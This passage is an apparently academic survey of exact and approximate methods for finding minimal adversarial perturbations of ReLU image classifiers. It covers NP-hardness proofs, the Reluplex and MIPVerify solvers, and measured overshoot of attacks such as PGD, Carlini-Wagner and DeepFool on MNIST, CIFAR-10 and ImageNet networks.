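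C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. With two inputs and 100 units, the limit is 5,051, which is easy to search. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, the limit is 2ⁿ.

Extra layers can make the number explode even with a single input. The function

t(r) = 2·ReLU(r) − 4·ReLU(r − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 as r goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at r = 1. Feeding its output into another copy of the same function gives two peaks instead of one, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies use only 40 units but create 2²⁰ pieces, or about a million.

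A one-nearest-neighbour classifier, by contrast, has one cell for each point it stores, so the number of cells never exceeds the size of its description.

### Searching a sample of the pieces

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, search some of the pieces and accept that they may miss the best one. Their attack works as follows:

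1. Take a training image from another class and move it towards the original image until it is just about to take the original label.
2. Pick a random point near the best adversarial image so far, usually on the side facing the original.
3. Find the linear piece that contains this point, and skip it if the search has already visited it.
4. Look for the closest misclassified image in that piece, stopping early if a lower bound shows that the piece cannot improve on the best result.
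5. Repeat for 400 or 500 pieces, then start again from other classes.

The attack searches near the best image because the boundary between two classes continues from one piece into the next. To save time, it solves each quadratic program only roughly, then checks that the result is misclassified. It never writes out the constraints in full, which allowed Croce and colleagues to attack a network with more than 2.8 million units.

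The results showed that testing with established attacks can badly overestimate robustness. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 test images for an MNIST network trained to resist l-infinity perturbations. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. PGD (projected gradient descent) searches within a fixed radius for an image with a high loss, here from 10,000 random starts.

| l2 radius | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | Piece search |
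|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |

The older attacks found no adversarial example within a radius of 2 for more than half of the images, but the piece search found one for nearly all of them.

The gap was much smaller on other networks. On three CIFAR-10 networks, Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly better on average, and the piece search was never more than 1.4 percentage points behind the best result. The piece search took 150 hours for 500 images, compared with 55 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

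The piece search doesn't always find the minimum either. On an MNIST network trained to resist l2 perturbations, it left 41.6% of images apparently robust at a radius of 2.5, while PGD left only 36.6%. So for at least 5% of the images, there was a closer adversarial example than the one the piece search found.

### A network that computes a formula

A network may have too many pieces to check one by one, but a cleverer method might skip nearly all of them, as the nearest-neighbour search does. Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any fast method works for every ReLU network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in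 NP, and most researchers believe that no such method exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause of a logical formula true. Each clause joins up to three variables, or their negations, with "or". If we can turn any such formula into a ReLU network that has an adversarial example exactly when the formula can be true, finding adversarial examples is at least as hard as 3SAT.

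One way to build the network gives each variable its own input between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. If u is the input for variable a, then "a" has the value u and "not a" has the value 1 − u. The value of a clause is the maximum of the values in it, and the value of the formula, h, is the minimum over its clauses. ReLU units can compute both operations:

max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q)

min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q).

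The network assigns the target class when h is at least 0.75. For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", with inputs u and v, this gives

h(u, v) = min(max(u, v), max(1 − u, 1 − v)).

| Input (u, v) | a or b | not a or not b | h | Target reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
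| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes, just |

The formula is true when exactly one variable is true, and the target region consists of two small squares in opposite corners of the box. The minimal perturbation from (0.5, 0.5) has an l-infinity size of 0.25.

The same construction works for any formula. If some assignment makes the formula true, setting each input to 1 for true and 0 for false gives h = 1, so an adversarial example exists. Conversely, if h is at least 0.75, every clause contains a value of at least 0.75. Reading each input of at least 0.75 as true and every other input as false then makes every clause true, because u and 1 − u cannot both be at least 0.75.

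If we add the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b" to the example, no assignment satisfies all four, so no valid input reaches the target class. An algorithm that always computes the minimal perturbation, or shows that none exists, could therefore solve 3SAT. This reduction is efficient because a formula with m clauses of three terms needs only 3m − 1 units.

A small network of this kind can have a target region made up of a huge number of separate pieces. For example, suppose 40 variables are split into 20 pairs, and exactly one variable in each pair must be true. The network has 79 units, and its target region consists of 2²⁰ separate boxes. A nearest-neighbour classifier with the same target region would need at least a million stored points, because no convex cell can cover two of the boxes. This formula is still easy to satisfy, because we can solve each pair separately. 3SAT is hard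 because clauses can share variables, so a choice that satisfies one clause may violate another.

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial attack on a ReLU network exists is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given an input and a radius, whether any input within that l-infinity radius has a different label. They extend the result to targeted attacks, other lp norms, including l1 and l2, and all classifiers that run in polynomial time.

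Their theorem assumes that inputs have a fixed precision, as image files do, so an adversarial example is easy to write down and check. Their network also uses the smallest gap between two input values to build sharp steps that turn each input into exactly 0 or 1.

Deciding whether an input is robust is coNP-complete, which means that the opposite problem, deciding whether an adversarial image exists, is NP-complete. An adversarial image proves that the input is not robust, since anyone can run the network on it to check. No known method gives a similarly short proof of robustness for every network.

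### Approximate answers can be hard too

Even approximating the smallest perturbation to within a guaranteed factor can be hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimal l1 perturbation within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every ReLU network with n units, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. They also give the factor as 0.99 ln n, which is about 9.1 for 10,000 units.

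The proof uses set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. The network has one input for each set. Each input starts at 0 and selects its set only when it is close to 1. The label changes only when the selected sets cover every element, so the minimal l1 perturbation is close to the number of sets in the smallest cover. Earlier work showed that this number is hard to approximate within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of elements. The network also needs units for other purposes, so the constant in front of the logarithm may be smaller if n instead counts every unit.

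Weng and colleagues also show that, under the stronger assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time, no algorithm can achieve this approximation in time 2 to the power o(nᶜ), for some constant c between 0 and 1.

The set cover argument doesn't work for l-infinity, where raising every input to 1 is no larger a perturbation than raising a single one. But if inputs are continuous, a small change to the logic network shows that approximating the minimum within any fixed factor is as hard as solving 3SAT. Suppose we lower the threshold for h from 0.75 to 0.5 + ε and add an extra input that starts at 0.5 and changes the label on its own when it reaches 1. The minimal l-infinity perturbation is then ε if the formula can be true and 0.5 if it can't. A method that always came within a factor smaller than 0.5/ε could distinguish these cases and so solve 3SAT, and we can make ε as small as we like. The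 same argument works for l1 and l2 with a small enough ε.

### Trained networks and the worst case

Assuming P ≠ NP, these theorems rule out a fast method that works for every ReLU network, but they don't show that trained networks are among the hard ones. In the logic network, the weights come from a formula instead of training data, and the original image is uniform grey.

Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely such networks are to arise naturally. Results for typical networks would require assumptions about the data and the training. They still expect the difficulty to matter in practice, because ReLU networks can learn functions at least as complex as logical formulas. But a network that can represent such a function won't necessarily learn one when trained to recognise digits.

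There is some evidence that trained networks are easier to analyse than the number of possible pieces suggests. Katz and colleagues tested their exact solver, Reluplex, on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units and therefore 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on/off combinations. The solver still proved several properties of these networks because it could ignore many units during the search. On a traffic-sign network, Croce and colleagues found that searching about 15 pieces gave almost the same perturbations as searching hundreds, although this doesn't prove that the perturbations were minimal. Marro and Lombardi found that, on small image networks, the smallest perturbation from several attacks was on average within a few per cent of the exact minimum.

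The problem is also easier within a small radius, because many units cannot switch on or off close to a given image. If no unit can switch within some radius, the network is linear there, and solving one convex program for each wrong class either finds the smallest adversarial perturbation within that radius or proves that there is none.

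## Small image networks solved exactly, and how far attacks overshot

Exact solvers for ReLU networks don't use the penalised problem, with its loss and penalty weight, so the region condition and the no-gap condition don't apply. They still have to search all of the network's linear pieces for the smallest perturbation. On small networks a solver can finish this search, and researchers can then measure how much longer an attack's perturbation is than the true minimum.

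### Searching over the radius

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and either returns a misclassified input within that radius or proves that there is none. Binary search turns these yes-or-no answers into a distance:

1. Run an attack, and take the size of its perturbation as the upper bound. Start the lower bound at 0.
2. Ask the verifier about the radius halfway between the bounds.
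3. If it returns a misclassified input, the distance to that input becomes the new upper bound.
4. If it proves that there is none, the radius becomes the new lower bound.
5. Repeat until the bounds are close enough, and keep the closest misclassified input.

In the wider of the two one-input ReLU networks, descent from 0 stopped at a perturbation of size 1, although the smallest adversarial perturbation is −0.5. Starting from an upper bound of 1, the verifier found −0.5 on its first query, then proved that no adversarial input exists within radius 0.25, 0.375 and so on. Ten queries narrowed the true distance to between 0.499 and 0.5.

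The proofs take most of the time. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It gives each ReLU unit one variable for its input and another for its output. During the search, these variables may temporarily break the rule that the output equals max(0, input), and Reluplex repairs them one at a time.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two hidden units. The units receive x and −x, and the network adds up their outputs. The question is whether the result can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. All variables start at 0, and the repairs go as follows:

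1. The network's output is too low, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The units' outputs must add up to 0.5, so raise the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule, so raise its input to 0.5.
4. That input must equal x, so raise x to 0.5.
5. The second unit's input must equal −x, so lower it to −0.5. Its output of 0 is already correct, and the search ends with x = 0.5.

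Reluplex answered this question without assuming that any unit was on or off. When repairs to the same unit keep failing, though, it has to split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. To keep splits rare, Katz and colleagues split on a unit only after five repairs. Each split also narrows the range of possible inputs to other units. After splits on about 10% of the units, these ranges often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

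The proofs are not quite certain, because Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth, but they say this does not guarantee a correct answer.

Reluplex is also slow. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, proving one property on 41 of the 45 networks took about 110 hours in total, and the other four timed out. Finding a minimal perturbation takes several such proofs. The method is still in use, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on it to verify convolutional networks.

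### One on/off variable for each undecided unit

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) minimised the size of the perturbation directly with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their program, MIPVerify, describes the whole network with linear constraints and on/off variables.

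Take a unit with input z and output y, and suppose we know that z always lies between l and u. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and y = 0. If l is at least 0, it is always on and y = z. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the program adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z to be at least 0. The four constraints therefore allow exactly the input-output pairs of a ReLU unit.

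The comparisons between scores are linear too. For the l-infinity norm, the program minimises a number t that is at least as large as the change to every pixel. The l1 norm needs one extra variable per pixel, and the l2 norm makes the objective quadratic. None of these norms adds on/off variables.

The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every binary variable a take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem convex and gives a lower bound on the minimal distance. It then fixes one of these variables at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, solves both problems, and keeps splitting in the same way. It drops any branch whose lower bound is at least the size of the smallest perturbation found so far. When no branches are left, that perturbation is minimal, up to the solver's tolerance.

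The wider one-input network needs only one split. Its three units have inputs r − 1.2, r − 1.5 and −r − 0.2. Since an attack has already found a perturbation of size 1, only values of r from −1 to 1 matter. In this range, the first two units are always off. The third has an input between −1.2 and 0.8, so it can be on or off. The score is then 1 − r − 5y.

| Value of a | What the constraints allow | Closest target point |
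|---|---|---|
| anything from 0 to 1 | y = 0.4 at r = 0, for a score of −1 | 0 |
| 0 | r ≥ −0.2, with score 1 − r | 1 |
| 1 | r ≤ −0.2, with score 2 + 4r | −0.5 |

The first row gives an uninformative lower bound of 0. The other two rows cover every possibility, so the minimal perturbation is −0.5. Descent found only the answer in the second row.

At a smaller radius, the solver may not need to split. If r is between −0.4 and 0.4, the third unit's input is between −0.6 and 0.2. With these tighter limits, the score stays at or above 0.4 even when a can take any value from 0 to 1. Solving the convex problem is therefore enough to prove that no adversarial input lies within a radius of 0.4.

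Solving time depends heavily on having good limits on each unit's input. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits by adding up the largest and smallest possible contributions from the previous layer. They then solve linear programs to tighten the limits, but only for units that are still undecided. In one test, they replaced the separate limits l and u with a single symmetric limit, as some earlier programs had done, and the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

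The number of undecided units affects the running time more than the total number does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional networks for MNIST with the same 4,804 units but different training methods. At an l-infinity radius of 0.1, one had an average of 121 undecided units per image and took 3.5 seconds. The other had 546 and took 136 seconds.

MIPVerify, which uses a general-purpose solver, found minimal l-infinity perturbations for MNIST digits 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. In earlier tests by Katz and colleagues, Gurobi, a commercial solver of this kind, failed to solve five of eight simple problems about two collision-avoidance networks within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. MIPVerify's tighter constraints probably explain much of the reversal, although the networks and problems also differed.

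Finding the minimal perturbation has since become a test problem for integer programming research. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses a language model to search for formulations that solvers can handle faster, includes the minimal targeted l1 perturbation of a ReLU network among its problems.

### Adversarial images that PGD missed

An exact solver can also check an attack at a fixed radius. Tjeng and colleagues checked PGD this way on four convolutional MNIST networks, each trained to resist l-infinity perturbations up to a different radius. For every test image, the solver either found an adversarial image or proved that none existed. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and counts only images that the network labelled correctly before perturbation.

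| Radius | Error without perturbation | Error found by PGD | True error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a radius of 0.4, robust accuracy was about 61% when estimated with PGD, but the true figure was 51%. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was much more likely to miss an image whose minimal perturbation was only just within the radius, where even a slight overshoot counts as a failure. The gap in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that PGD's perturbations were far too long.

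### The overshoot on 90 cases

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far attacks overshot the smallest perturbation. They took 10 MNIST images and tried to make a network label each one as each of the nine other digits, which made 90 cases. The network had 24 units in each hidden layer and labelled 97% of digits correctly. They also tested a version given adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images that an attack finds against it.

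For each case, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and then used Reluplex to narrow down the minimal distance to within 0.001. The table covers only the cases where Reluplex finished.

| Network | Norm | Cases solved | Attack's average | True average | Average gap per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
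| Adversarially trained | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentage gaps in the individual cases, so it differs from the gap between the two averages. The l1 cases were harder for Reluplex partly because it has no built-in absolute value. Carlini and colleagues wrote |r| as ReLU(2r) − r, which added 784 units to a network that had fewer than 100.

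Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases, the minimal perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one Carlini and Wagner's attack found, so the attack's perturbation was 43% to 67% longer than necessary. These errors suggest mainly that the attack failed the global-solution condition, because its truncated margin loss can meet the other two. Carlini and colleagues also attribute the errors to gradient descent finding a local minimum.

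In the worst cases, descent began by moving away from the minimal perturbation, as it does in the one-input network. When it started a small step from the original image towards the known answer, it found that answer. Small random steps did not help much, which is unsurprising because with 784 pixels a random step barely moves in any particular direction.

If the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it also often did badly for others. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact answers improved on the attack by 21% to 47%, depending on the target. Trying several targets and keeping the shortest perturbation therefore protects less against overshooting than it would if the errors were independent.

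The solved cases were not typical, because Reluplex mostly finished those with short perturbations. On the ordinary network, the attack's average l-infinity distance was 0.042 for the 38 solved cases and 0.063 for all 90, so it must have been about 0.078 for the 52 unsolved ones. The difference was even greater in l1, where the average was 1.9 for the six solved cases and about 8 for the others.

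For the unsolved cases, the best perturbation Reluplex found before running out of time gives only another upper bound on the minimum size. Including these cases lowers the average l-infinity gap on the ordinary network from 11.6% to 6.0%, but this figure understates the attack's error because a complete search might have found smaller perturbations.

The overshoot had little effect on the comparison between the two networks. In the 35 l-infinity cases that Reluplex solved on both, adversarial training increased the true average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Based on the attack's results, the factor was 4.3. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the minimal perturbation was smaller after adversarial training, by an average of 12.8%.

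### A larger comparison

Six years later, Marro and Lombardi compared the perturbations that attacks found with the exact l-infinity minima for 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways each: normally, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training that also removed many weights and made units less likely to switch on or off. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters.

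The researchers ran seven attacks on each image and kept the smallest perturbation. MIPVerify then searched for the exact minimum, using the attacks' results as a starting upper bound, with a two-hour time limit for its main run. The experiments took about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs.

In the cases MIPVerify solved, the shortest perturbation the attacks found was on average 4.09% too long for MNIST and 2.21% too long for CIFAR-10. The table gives this overshoot for each network, with the share of images solved in brackets. Hidden-unit counts follow from the layer sizes.

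| Architecture | Hidden units | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 100 | 1.5% (95.4%) | 2.5% (99.6%) | 2.1% (82.5%) |
| MNIST B | 256 | 3.4% (74.6%) | 4.3% (85.7%) | 4.8% (75.6%) |
| MNIST C | 288 | 4.5% (86.2%) | 8.8% (97.3%) | 4.8% (95.6%) |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1,800 | 1.6% (81.2%) | 4.4% (82.5%) | 0.3% (92.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 B | 980 | 1.4% (56.3%) | 3.2% (58.9%) | 1.4% (81.7%) |
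| CIFAR-10 C | 464 | 2.1% (100%) | 3.1% (100%) | 2.4% (100%) |

For all six architectures, the overshoot was larger after adversarial training than after normal training. Attacks therefore slightly exaggerated how much adversarial training helped. The effect was largest on MNIST C, where the attacks would overstate the improvement by about 4%.

A single attack did much worse than all seven used together. The next table gives the average overshoot for some of the attacks across all nine networks for each dataset.

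| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient (a single step) | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

The ranking of attacks changes with the dataset. DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but one of the weaker ones on MNIST. An attack with a poor average can still be useful in combination with others. Brendel and Bethge's attack was only middling on MNIST, but removing it raised the combined overshoot from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did.

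More computation did not always reduce the overshoot. Attack settings that needed less computation, about eight hours on one desktop computer, overshot by an average of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly lower than the one from the settings that needed more.

### Correcting for the overshoot

An attack that always overshot by exactly 10% would measure distances as well as an exact solver, because we could divide its answer by 1.1. Marro and Lombardi therefore tested how well a straight line could relate the attacks' distances to the true ones. R², which measures how much of the variation in one distance the line accounts for and equals 1 for a perfect fit, averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10.

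R² can be high even when some individual errors are large, particularly if the distances vary widely between images, so a second test is more informative. For each network, Marro and Lombardi fitted a line meant to overestimate the true distance for only 1% of images. On images they had not used for fitting, every network's line overestimated the distance for an average of 0.9% to 1.2% of images.

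They needed exact minima for many images on the same network to fit such a line. Exact minima are not available for a full-size network, and the results for small networks do not show what correction a larger one would need. Even among their 18 small networks, the overshoot varied from 0.3% to 8.8%.

### The images that the solver did not finish

These averages exclude every image for which MIPVerify could not prove it had found the minimum. On average, this left out 11.95% of the MNIST images and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 images. For the normally trained CIFAR-10 B network, it left out almost 44%.

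Attacks may well do worst on the unsolved images. When an image has many undecided units nearby, the solver has more branches to search, and descent may also have more local minima to get stuck in. The earlier comparison showed that solved and unsolved cases can differ greatly, at least in the length of their perturbations.

Including the excluded images would probably not change the overall averages dramatically. If the attacks overshot by 20% on all of them, the average would rise to about 6% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 C is a partial check because MIPVerify solved every image on all three versions of it. Its average overshoot was 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for CIFAR-10 A and 2.0% for CIFAR-10 B. The difference is small and may come from the architecture rather than the missing images.

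The choice of networks is another reason for caution. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures that balanced accuracy against how often MIPVerify could finish. The normally trained CIFAR-10 networks were only 48% to 56% accurate. If networks that are easy for an exact solver are also easy for attacks, the measured overshoots will be smaller than on networks people would actually use.

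### L-BFGS against exact optimisation

Neither of these two comparisons included the 2013 procedure. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, by Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), compared L-BFGS with exact solvers, but on a different problem. The task was to find the input in a fixed region that maximised a linear function of the network's outputs, such as the difference between two scores. This problem has no distance to minimise and no penalty weight to search for.

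They tested L-BFGS, PGD and the single-step fast gradient method on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and for locating an aircraft on a taxiway. L-BFGS came closest to the exact maxima, with a median time of 0.35 seconds, but some gaps between approximate and exact answers were still substantial. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs and the taxiway networks have 128, so these searches were also much smaller than a search over an MNIST image.

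These results suggest that L-BFGS, the solver used in the 2013 procedure, can be a good local solver for some ReLU networks, but they don't show whether the region condition or the no-gap condition holds.

Strong and colleagues tested how often exact solvers could find minimal perturbations, but did not compare those perturbations with the ones attacks find. They used four MNIST networks with 10 or 20 layers and up to 800 units, and looked for the smallest l-infinity perturbation up to 0.05 that would produce a chosen wrong digit. Within two hours per case, MIPVerify solved 61 of 200 cases and binary search with a newer version of Reluplex solved 29. A variant of that newer version that minimised the distance directly solved 14, although it did better than the other two methods on the collision-avoidance networks.

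### When the time limit decides

An exact solver that runs out of time gives only bounds, and the best answer it has found may be worse than an attack's. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024) saw this in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 500 units. Their heuristic finds the best point in one region where the network is linear, steps into the next region in the same direction, and repeats until the result stops improving.

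The heuristic and Gurobi were each given an hour per image on 50 images. The task was to make a likely but wrong class outscore the predicted class by as much as possible within an l1 radius of 5, so the comparison did not measure minimal distances. In 10% of cases, the heuristic found an adversarial image and Gurobi did not. The heuristic's best lead was at least 1% better than Gurobi's in 68% of cases, and the reverse was true in 30%.

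Whether an exact solver finishes in time depends on more than the network's size. Tjeng and colleagues checked a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at a fixed l-infinity radius of 8/255, and their solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The network had been trained with a method designed to make robustness easier to prove, and it mislabelled 73% of the unperturbed test images. On an MNIST network with just 500 units, the solver could only narrow the error rate to between 14.4% and 30.8% at a radius of 0.1, because an average of 298 units per image were undecided and many searches did not finish within 20 minutes.

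## Full-size image networks: upper bounds from attacks

Exact solvers ran out of time on MNIST networks with 500 units, and networks for ordinary photographs have hundreds of thousands. For these larger networks, attacks provide the only practical upper bounds on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

Szegedy and colleagues found the first such bounds in 2013 by running their penalised search on AlexNet, a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Over 64 randomly chosen examples, the root mean square change per pixel averaged 0.006508, or about 1.7 of the 256 brightness levels. AlexNet classified all the altered photographs they printed as ostriches.

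Each altered image shows that a perturbation of the size used is enough to change the classification, but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The average of 0.006508 is therefore only an upper bound, and there is no lower bound to compare it with. AlexNet is not guaranteed to meet any of the three conditions for exactness.

Later researchers kept the problem posed in 2013 but replaced the penalised search with other methods. Attacks that look for the smallest adversarial perturbation, instead of any adversarial perturbation within a fixed radius, are called minimum-norm attacks.

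### DeepFool: treating the network as linear

DeepFool repeatedly applies the hyperplane formula for linear classifiers, each time using linear approximations of the scores at the current image. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2%, because the steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it.

On a linear classifier, the first step gives the exact smallest untargeted perturbation, apart from the extra 2%, as long as the result is a valid image.

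DeepFool can miss the smallest perturbation even when the curved boundary is simple. In the earlier example of the ellipse u²/9 + v² ≤ 1, the nearest exit from (2, 0) is 0.71 away. With the score 1 − u²/9 − v², the slope at that point is straight along u. The linear approximation reaches zero at (3.25, 0), which is already outside the ellipse, so DeepFool stops there. Its perturbation has length 1.25 before the final 2% is added, which is 77% too long. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say their method is greedy and may not converge to the minimal perturbation. Each step is the shortest one from the current image under the linear approximation, but the sum of the steps need not be the shortest route from the original.

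On four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's perturbations were between 4% and 23% shorter on average than those from the 2013 search. DeepFool was also much faster, taking 1.1 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network, where the 2013 search took more than 50. On two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.27% and 0.19% of the image's l2 length. The DeepFool paper gives no figures for the 2013 search on these two networks.

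### Carlini and Wagner: a better penalty

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but computed the truncated margin loss from the network's raw scores. They also replaced each pixel with a function of a new variable. The function's values stay between 0 and 1, so the solver could ignore the box constraint. They chose the penalty weight with 20 rounds of binary search, each with up to 10,000 descent steps.

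This method is exact for linear classifiers in l2, up to the solver's tolerance. In the two-class example, its version of the penalised problem minimises t² + c·max(0, 5 − 5t), where c multiplies the loss. The solution is t = 1, the correct length, whenever c is at least 0.4.

The l-infinity version is less precise. That norm depends only on the pixel with the largest change, so a descent step that shrinks this change can make another pixel's change the largest, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a limit τ, and lower τ by 10% each time the attack succeeds with all changes within that limit. Even on a linear classifier, the final answer can be about 11% too large, because the search tests no limits between τ and 0.9τ.

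On a deep network, the main risk is that the search stops at a local minimum. To reduce this risk, the search is restarted from random points no farther from the original image than the best adversarial image found so far. In the wider one-input ReLU network, where descent from 0 returned a perturbation of size 1 instead of 0.5, each restart has a 40% chance of finding the smallest perturbation. The odds can be far worse with many pixels. On small MNIST networks, exact solvers found an average gap of 11.6% in l-infinity between the attack's perturbation and the smallest one.

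On 1,000 ImageNet images and the Inception v3 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack found perturbations with an average l2 length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Since 0.32 is itself an upper bound on the true minimum average, DeepFool's average was at least 2.8 times that minimum. On the small networks that exact solvers could handle, DeepFool's perturbations were on average only 6% to 22% larger than the smallest possible. Those tests used l-infinity, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to apply a correction from small networks to large ones.

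### Searching over the radius

DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) and FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) use a radius instead of a penalty weight. They alternate between changing the perturbation's direction to make a wrong label more likely and resizing the perturbation to fit the current radius. The radius shrinks if the result changes the label and grows otherwise. FMN shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far, a rule that Scionis and colleagues adopt in their own attack.

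For a two-class linear classifier, the first gradient already gives the direction of the smallest l2 perturbation, so only its length remains to be found. If the radius changes by 5% at a time, the best successful perturbation will be at most 5% too long, and smaller changes later in the search remove the remaining error.

With more classes, the choice of loss matters again. In the linear example with three classes, the minimal perturbation is (1, 0), but a radius search that minimises cross-entropy settles near (1, 0.57), as the penalised search did, so removing the penalty weight does not fix the problem with the region condition.

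The radius also gives no information about where to look. In the wider one-input network, the search finds the exit at 1 and then tries slightly smaller perturbations on the same side, which all fail. It misses the exit at −0.5, which is well inside the radius, because every slope between −0.2 and 1 points away from that exit.

### Walking along the boundary

Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from an input that the network already misclassifies, such as an image from another class. It first moves towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. Then it repeatedly solves a small optimization problem to find the point closest to the original that is in the box, near the current point and on the tangent plane to the boundary.

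For a two-class linear classifier, the boundary is its own tangent plane, so the walk ends at the exact answer. On the ellipse, moving closer to (2, 0) from any point on the curve except its far left and right ends leads to one of the two nearest exits, at a distance of 0.71.

In the one-input network, the attack's result depends on its starting point. If it finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the start and the original, starting at −1 leads to the correct exit, −0.5, while starting at 2 leads to 1. On a deep network, the boundary may consist of separate pieces, and a walk along one piece cannot cross to another. The attack is still useful alongside others because it can reach the boundary from directions that descent from the original image would never take.

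FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) combines this idea with DeepFool's linear steps. It projects both the current image and the original onto the same hyperplane, then moves to a point between the two projections. Once the label changes, it steps back towards the original. On a two-class linear classifier, it gives the exact answer, because the original's projection is the closest point on the boundary. On a deep network, the pull towards the original corrects some of DeepFool's drift, but the hyperplanes approximate the boundary only near the current image.

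### When the slopes disappear

All these attacks rely on gradients. Gradient masking is any property of a network that makes its gradients useless to an attack without moving the decision boundary farther from the input. The attack then stops early or moves in unhelpful directions, and it returns a long perturbation or none at all, so the network looks more robust than it is.

Defensive distillation, the defence that cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%, did this through rounding. It has four steps:

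1. Train a network with a modified softmax that first divides every score by a constant T, called the temperature. Carlini and Wagner used T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives to each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities, again with T = 100.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

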